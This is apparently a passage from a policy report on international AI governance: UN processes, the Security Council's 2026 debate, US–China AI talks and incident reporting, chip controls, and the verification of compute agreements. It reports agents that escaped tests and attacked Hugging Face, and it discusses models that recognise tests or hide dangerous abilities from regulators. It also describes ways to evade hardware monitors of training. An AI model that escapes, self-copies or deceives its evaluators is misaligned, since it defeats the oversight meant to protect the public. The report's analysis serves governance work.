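| Safety | Encourages testing and risk management before and after release | Mentions safe AI but gives little detail |
| Human rights | Asks states not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law | A minor theme |
| Trade and technology | Closing digital divides, with technology transfer on agreed terms | Open and non-discriminatory conditions for business |

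The United States and China supported each other's resolutions. China's wording on business can be read as a complaint about American controls on chip exports, but it was general enough for Washington to accept. The two governments agreed easily because neither resolution called for a government to restrict its own laboratories.

### The countries left out

In September 2024 a UN advisory body published the report "Governing AI for Humanity". Secretary-General Guterres had created the body in 2023 with 39 members, including technology executives, officials and academics, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The report covered seven international initiatives outside the UN, among them the OECD's principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The G7 countries had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries, or 61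 percent of the UN's members, had taken part in none, and most of those were in the global South.

It is easy to read too much into the figure, because it leaves out agreements inside the UN system, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every country adopted. It also predates the Paris and New Delhi summits, which brought in many more governments. Exclusion from writing technical standards and testing models matters more, and it has changed much less.

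These governments mostly want access to the technology. The organisers of the UN's first meeting on AI governance received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity here includes electricity, internet connections, computing power, data in local languages, and officials who understand the systems they buy. A health ministry that cannot afford to run a frontier model gains little from rules on how developers must test it, although an escaped model could also attack the ministry's computers.

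The wish for access can conflict with safety policy. Openly released models are the cheapest way for a poorer country to use advanced AI on its own terms, but nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous. Richer countries fear dependence too. French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he did not want anyone to become "the vassal of one of the great powers", according to The New Indian Express' *AI risks, Iran war to take center stage at UN*. He proposed that countries build an open-source frontier model together, which would extend the recall problem to the most capable systems.

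### The scientific panel

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025, and the Dialogue formally began a month later, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) reported.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and do not represent their governments or employers (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, another scientific report for governments, but the panel's subject is wider. Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 has chapters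 on the economy, human rights, democracy and child safety as well as security, and it reaches many governments that had no part in the earlier Safety Report.

The panel wrote that science cannot yet guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious use, according to Free Times' *UN AI Summit in Geneva Urges Global Guardrails* (2026). This is a weaker claim than saying that a catastrophe is likely, and it is closer to Price's argument that the burden of proof lies with people who want to dismiss the danger.

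The panel can also work quickly. In September it published a brief on the agents that had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. Its next full report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives higher figures: over 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. By either count, it was far broader than any of the summits.

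Guterres asked the meeting to give priority to safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD (2026)). However, the delegations differed in the attention they gave to human rights. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the national statements found no mention of human rights by Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law.

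These differences do not simply follow the line between rich and poor countries. Japan is a rich democracy that has signed the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. A short speech also shows only what a government chose to stress that day. Still, a binding UN text built around access would find a majority more easily than one built around human rights, which would meet resistance. The same scholars thought the Dialogue might produce real commitments only on access. They found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

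The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw agreement on AI's promise for development and on the need to close gaps in computing power, data and skills. The protection of children also came up often. The summary is the co-chairs' own account, which states did not negotiate, so no government has to defend or carry out anything in it.

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identifies the basic difficulty. The UN claims legitimacy because every country takes part on equal terms, but this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, are to work towards common understandings on priority subjects. This is a modest goal for a process in its second year, but it is more than the first meeting attempted.

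### The call for red lines

A group of scientists and politicians had asked for something much firmer. On 22 September 2025 Ressa, who was not yet co-chair of the panel, announced a "global call for AI red lines" in a speech at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it at the start, including ten Nobel laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, with strong enforcement and an independent body to implement the agreement.

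The signatories named no definite lines. Their examples came from both research traditions: mass surveillance, social scoring and the impersonation of people from one, and systems that copy themselves and the design of biological weapons from the other. The range of examples helped the call attract support, much as the brevity of the 2023 extinction statement had.

The examples also require different kinds of rule. A ban on a use, such as social scoring, applies to the government or company doing the scoring, while a ban on a behaviour, such as a model copying itself without permission, applies to the developer. The developer must make sure that the model will not do it even when a user asks. Governments have long experience with bans on uses, but a ban on a behaviour depends on tests showing that a model will never do something, which is hard to prove when models can recognise a test.

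Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded within days, telling the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. By early December 2026, with less than a month left before the signatories' deadline, governments had not agreed on any global red lines.

### The Security Council in September 2026

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI in 2023. The United States warned against using AI for censorship or repression, and China wanted to keep it from turning into a "runaway horse". The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that month, argued that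 AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it spreads expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened non-public files.

Bengio and three company leaders spoke first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards for testing models, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted stronger rules on disclosing incidents, but he also said that fear leads to bad decisions and that the biggest risk was the gap in power between a few companies and countries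 and everyone else (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). Hugging Face had been the victim of the incident that safety researchers cite most, but Delangue's concern was closer to the one in "Stochastic Parrots" than to theirs.

Bengio told governments not to accept the claim that developers are trapped in a race, because the race is "the product of choices" by those companies, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported. He is right that laboratories choose to train larger models, though the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories had a point that no company can slow down alone.

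The five permanent members gave very different answers. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism. Russia's representative replied, in effect, that each state should decide for itself how people control AI, and that any dialogue must be between governments and proceed by consensus. Shang and Tan (2026) reported both positions in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and gave development and security equal weight.

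In the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that governments could not "outsource to private companies" the duty to protect their people. He called for rigorous testing and a single set of global principles and standards. Britain still has no frontier AI law of its own, but it wants to pursue these principles and standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

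Kratsios, speaking for the United States, again rejected any global scheme of control. He said each country's legislators should make the rules for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*), although Congress had passed no general AI law. He also argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, and that international bodies should share good practice instead (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). This is a fair objection to writing detailed global rules now, but a poor one to Amodei's requests for shared tests and incident reports, because governments would come to understand the technology through them.

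The UN Security Council can bind every state without waiting for ratifications. In 2004 it required all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require countries to make developers test whether their models help people build such weapons. But the September meeting was a briefing with no resolution proposed, and any of the five permanent members can veto one. A resolution that only banned using AI to make biological weapons might pass, because a 1972 treaty already forbids states to make them by any means. It would add little unless it also placed duties on developers, and it would then start to resemble the global regulation that Kratsios had ruled out.

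## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China can make promises to each other about AI without a Security Council vote or dozens of ratifications. They held their first formal talks on AI in 2024 and returned to the subject in 2026. By early December 2026 they had agreed in writing to hold an AI dialogue and to open a channel for reporting incidents. In the same months, the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models and tightened its controls on chips.

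### California, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to compare views on technical risks and complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over those restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second session before Biden left office.

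The main concrete result came from the presidents themselves, who affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments published the commitment. It was easier to agree on than most AI questions because neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine and no laboratory had to change its work. Still, the commitment was new for China, whereas the United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. China had also suspended arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over weapons sales to Taiwan.

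The commitment covers only the final decision. Suppose software that analyses radar data wrongly reports a missile attack, and a president has ten minutes to respond. A human would still decide, as the two leaders promised, but based on the software's mistake. The statement does not restrict AI in early warning systems or conventional weapons, and neither country can check what the other has built into its command system. The statement also does not cover models that escape from tests or help people make biological weapons.

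### The scientists' red lines

Scientists from both countries agreed on much more, which was easier for them because they could commit nobody but themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, began near Oxford in October 2023. The participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao from China. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed that no AI system should:

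- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to do any of these things

Enforcing the other four red lines depends on the last, because a test for self-copying is worthless if the model can hide the ability. The scientists also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines specific enough to verify.

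Government bodies later raised some of the same concerns. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul named deception and unauthorised self-copying as severe risks, though China did not sign their statement. The Chinese standards committee TC260 listed self-copying among future dangers that September. The scientists may have influenced both texts, but these worries were already common among safety researchers. Neither the United States nor China has made the five lines into rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to crossing the fourth, and no government had a duty to respond.

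### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai were more positive and wrote that the meeting had brought AI "into a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that Beijing wanted calm partly to forestall new American tariffs and export controls.

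Talks on AI became more specific in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a way to communicate, not a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen was controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said these were not part of the discussion.

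Five days later, after Trump received Xi in Washington, the governments published almost identical paragraphs on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout.

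| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Proposal for mutual alerts about serious AI incidents | "Candid" exchanges on AI; no mention of the proposal |
| Washington, 24–25 September | Dialogue and incident channel agreed | The same, in nearly the same words |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump and Bessent described guardrails and human involvement in military decisions | More cooperation on AI, which must remain under human control |

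The United States and China agreed on wording in September without agreeing on policy. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments also did not explain which incidents would require a message or what the message would contain.

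China's Foreign Ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstandings, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These military efforts are not specific to AI, but an AI incident that looked like an attack would quickly become a military matter.

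In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's aims. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The plan to share testing practices was more ambitious than the alert channel because it concerned how laboratories work before anything goes wrong.

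### What the leaders said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Press reports afterwards said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an NBC interview in which Trump said it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that the leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", and he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

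According to the Chinese readout, Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, 2026). The readout also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The White House had not published an account in the first days after the meeting, so there was no American text to compare with Trump's remarks. The leaders seem to have shared an interest in having some safety rules, but not to have agreed on any particular rule.

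The statement about military decisions has a similarly weak basis. Bessent made it on the business channel CNBC, and the written statements after the talks did not include it. He also gave two versions in one interview, saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI system that picks a single target for a drone might break the first rule and comply with the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds and has hardly any control over the decisions.

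The new promise is broader than the one made in Lima but less firm. The Lima statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

Both militaries have reasons to interpret it loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare to expand the use of AI and drones. Keeping a person in each decision takes time, and a commander who doubts the other side's restraint will be reluctant to accept that delay.

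### What the incident channel needs

If AI agents built by an American laboratory escaped during a test and shut down a Shanghai hospital's computers, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government. A warning would help only if the laboratory noticed the escape and told US officials, one of them judged it serious enough to pass on, and a competent official in Beijing answered.

The first requirement is a domestic duty to report. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, told VOA that both governments would need to make major AI companies report serious incidents. No US federal law requires this, although California and Illinois have state laws that do. China's generative AI rules cover services offered to the public, so they probably wouldn't apply to an unreleased model. Even with a legal duty, a company may fail to report an incident if it doesn't know what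 its agents are doing, as European officials complained in November.

The governments must then agree on a threshold. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but with a victim in China, would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many messages that officials stop reading them, while a high one could delay the warning until after the damage. It would help to have two levels, with technical notices for break-ins and an immediate call to political leaders for anything that affects nuclear command or similar systems. Melanie Sisson, also of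 Brookings, suggested such urgency for nuclear systems.

An emergency communication channel also works only if someone answers. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. China also declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Political leaders may choose not to respond during a crisis, so it would help if each side named technical staff who exchange routine messages in quiet times and whose job includes replying. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing also wants the two countries to agree on categories of incidents and emergency procedures.

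Protecting sensitive information may be the hardest part. A detailed warning would help the recipient stop the agents, but it could also reveal a software flaw that the recipient might use against others, or show how good the model is at hacking. The two sides could agree on a short form that gives the time, the affected systems and the way to cut off access, but leaves out the model's design. The recipient would still have to decide whether to believe the incident was an accident, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message.

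The channel is therefore useful mainly for accidents and criminal attacks, which neither government wants. Sun argued that it does not require strategic trust, only that both countries recognize they are vulnerable. That seems right for a first warning, but less so for the technical details that would make the warning most useful. American laboratories would probably have had more to report in 2026 than Chinese ones. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became public that year, along with one involving the Chinese company Moonshot.

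### Chips and rented computers

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips and much chipmaking equipment to China, originally to keep China from using them for weapons and surveillance. The Trump administration has loosened some limits, and in November 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips.

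Export controls originally applied only to physical chips, so a Chinese company could rent chips in a data centre in another country, train a model there and download the weights without any restricted chip entering China. An H200 is about as fast as the chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1, so a company that rented as many H200s as Meta used could train a model of that size in a little over two months.

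On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. It also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI dialogue with China, so his own department is responsible for one of the main sources of friction in those talks.

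Data centre operators can follow such a rule only if they know who their customers are, including those that rent through a subsidiary or middleman. SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to collect similar information for safety reasons. The same records could help enforce an international agreement to limit large training runs, but China is unlikely to welcome them while Washington uses them to shut out Chinese companies.

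China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China can also restrict supplies. It has suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. Chinese officials see the chip rules as an attempt to hold back their country's development, which affects how they hear American safety proposals.

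### Distillation and the supply-chain accord

A company can also use distillation to get some of the benefit of an American model without spending as much on training. It sends a stronger model large numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but the dispute is about Chinese companies doing it with American models without permission.

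In a memo before the Beijing summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. China called the accusation "groundless".

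The accusation matters for safety because a copied model may gain some of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and its developer may then publish the weights. The commercial motive for the accusation is just as clear, since distillation makes it cheaper to catch up with American laboratories. The accusation also complicates the exchange of testing methods that Bessent announced. Detailed test results might show a competitor which abilities to copy, and an American company that regards DeepSeek as a thief will not want to share them.

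In mid-November the United States also agreed with eight partners to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. VOA counted nine partners in the San Francisco Declaration, which appears to be the same accord. For the American government, a shared supply chain reduces China's ability to stop production by withholding minerals. China has long opposed such exclusive groups, and the accord gives it another reason to doubt that safety is Washington's main concern.

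### Why both governments keep talking

In June, Bessent said that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he added that Chinese models were behind "any SI-based attack that you see" and that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier to defend against them. The first November claim is wrong, because OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. The second is stronger, since a better model can help find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them. Bessent's argument for the incident channel, that the two strongest AI powers should know more about each other, better addresses accidents at the leading laboratories.

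China wants access to chips, time to build its own, and protection from incidents caused by other countries' models. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that Beijing considers Washington's "zero sum" thinking the main problem. A dialogue that leaves the chip controls in place offers China little of what it wants most. But it gives Chinese officials a way to ask about American incidents, and it may help Xi preserve his relationship with Trump.

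That relationship seems to have kept the talks going. China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after the new chip rule, whereas in 2024 it had suspended arms control talks because of a dispute over Taiwan. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's readout mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Avoiding the subject may have made the meeting easier, but it left the largest disagreement unresolved.

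Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reported. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to give up an advantage. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, a week after the new Congress convenes, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls.

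## Why no binding global agreement on frontier AI followed

Since 2023, states and companies have accepted many international texts on AI. In early December 2026 the main ones stood as follows.

| Instrument | Date | Members | Binding? | Reaches frontier developers? | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023 | Written by the G7; about 20 organisations report on it | No | Yes | Companies' own reports |
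| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | No | No | No check |
| Two UN General Assembly resolutions | March and July 2024 | All 193 UN members | No | No | No check |
| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | No | No check |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | 20 companies | No | Yes | No official check; outside groups grade the companies |
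| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Once in force | As far as each state chooses | Parties' own reports |
| US–China statement on nuclear decisions | November 2024 | Two countries | No | No | No check |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | No | If developers cooperate | Joint tests of models, not of compliance |
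| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries and several organisations | No | No | No check |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Open to all UN members | No | No | No check |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | No | Through voluntary measures | No check |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Two countries | No | No | No check |
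| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | United States and nine partners | No | No | No check |

None of the texts that address developers directly is binding.

### Rivalry as a two-state game

The most obvious explanation is rivalry between the United States and China. A small model shows how rivalry could block an agreement both would prefer. In it, two states each choose whether to restrain frontier development or race ahead. The payoffs are illustrative, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

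| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race in the same way. In its model, a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety loses ground if its rival keeps going.

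The result depends on the 4. A state that races alone might lose control of what it builds, and the damage would not stop at the other state's border. Suppose that because of this shared danger racing alone pays only 2. Restraint is now the better answer to restraint (3 against 2), while racing is still the better answer to racing (1 against 0). If A thinks that B will restrain with probability p, its expected payoffs are

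restrain: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

race: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is rational when 3p is at least 1 + p, that is, when p is at least 50 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this kind. Restraint requires less trust when a race would be worse for everyone. If the payoff from mutual racing were 0.5 instead of 1, for example, a p of one third would be enough.

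Inspection can help even with the first set of payoffs. Suppose B detects A's cheating with probability d and then races too, which leaves A with 1 instead of 4. A's expected payoff from cheating is then 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. If d is at least one third, this is no more than the 3 that A gets by keeping the agreement, so A gains nothing by cheating.

This assumes that A is sure B is honest. Suppose instead that A has doubts, and gets 1 if it catches B cheating but 0 if B cheats undetected. A should then restrain itself only if the probability p that B is honest is at least (1 − d)/(2d), where d is the chance of detecting cheating. If d is one third, A must be certain that B is honest. If d is 50 percent, p must be at least 50 percent, and if d is 80 percent, p must be at least 12.5 percent.

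*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similarly hopeful result with different numbers. It values winning the race at no more than about 1.5 times the cooperative outcome and puts the chance of catastrophe without coordination at about 10 percent. A state would then need roughly a three-in-four chance of winning before defection looked rational. This threshold follows if losing is worth nothing, since 1/(1.5 × 0.9) is about 0.74.

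These models leave out a great deal. More than two players are involved, companies build the systems, and a new government may see the payoffs differently from the last one. Because the United States is ahead, the same limit would burden the two countries unequally. Real states also deal with each other repeatedly, can restrain themselves partly, and may mistake innocent activity for cheating.

President Trump's statements suggest that he sees something close to the first game. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", the German Marshall Fund reported. In November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,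 2025) observed that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be retreating from more ambitious rules for fear of falling behind. The two governments' promises to each other do not restrict the race either. Scott Bessent said that the November understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

But rivals have limited dangerous technology before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Rivalry also cannot explain why friendly European states have no treaty on testing frontier models, or why Britain, which has no lead over China to protect, has passed no law of its own. It explains the lack of limits on training much better than the lack of less demanding duties, such as reporting accidents, because a government can tell its rival about an escaped agent without giving up its lead.

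### What inspectors could check

To verify an agreement on frontier AI, inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips are, which large data centres exist, what the chips are computing, and how the resulting models perform in tests.

Chips and data centres are the easiest to check. Few factories make advanced chips, so a register could follow each chip from the factory. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Training runs are harder to check, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. To check an evaluation, inspectors must make sure the model they are testing is the one the company trained or uses.

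Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle each could show compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but a disciplined group could keep quiet. A determined state could probably still get around the technical layers, because engineers have not built or tested many of the devices.

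*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rated 20 methods in April 2026, found the same gap. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection. Counting operations inside a chip, or proving mathematically how a company trained a model, still needed research. On-chip counting might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Governments can demand such features only while a few manufacturers dominate, and the paper estimates their dominance will end between 2032 and 2036.

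Laboratory results have improved since then. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they told training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Their best method still caught at least 98 percent of the training they disguised, and the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

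*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested another approach, a monitor that is calibrated on recordings of permitted work and meant to raise an alarm at anything else. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator could hide one form of training completely by slipping 90 seconds of training into the half-hour or so of recordings used to set the alarm's threshold.

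Each experiment used one chip, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384. If every chip in such a cluster raised false alarms at the rate Kimpson found, inspectors would get about 1,900 an hour. Inspectors could combine signals from many chips, but neither study tested this. Monitoring traffic between chips might help, though the gateway device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is so far only a schematic design.

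A developer could also divide a training run among several sites. Small companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Those models are far below the frontier, but inspectors who watch only the largest data centres would miss training of this kind.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) looked at how states solved a similar problem. Under the non-proliferation treaties, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and watch the facilities. They also follow up tips from intelligence agencies about secret sites. The strongest of these systems have no known major failures. Earlier inspectors focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly built a weapon despite inspections, and governments then gave inspectors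 much stronger powers.

Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of inspecting AI chips would be no worse than those states had managed with nuclear weapons. Many states agreed to disclose the location of their nuclear plants, so they could conceivably agree to disclose their data centres. The strongest inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

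The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other respects. Border guards can detect radioactive material but not a chip in a suitcase. About 300 sensor stations can detect a nuclear explosion, while a training run looks from outside much like any other heavy use of a data centre. A trained model, unlike a warhead, can also be copied as a file. Baker also thought that states would accept less expense and intrusion for AI because they gave it lower priority.

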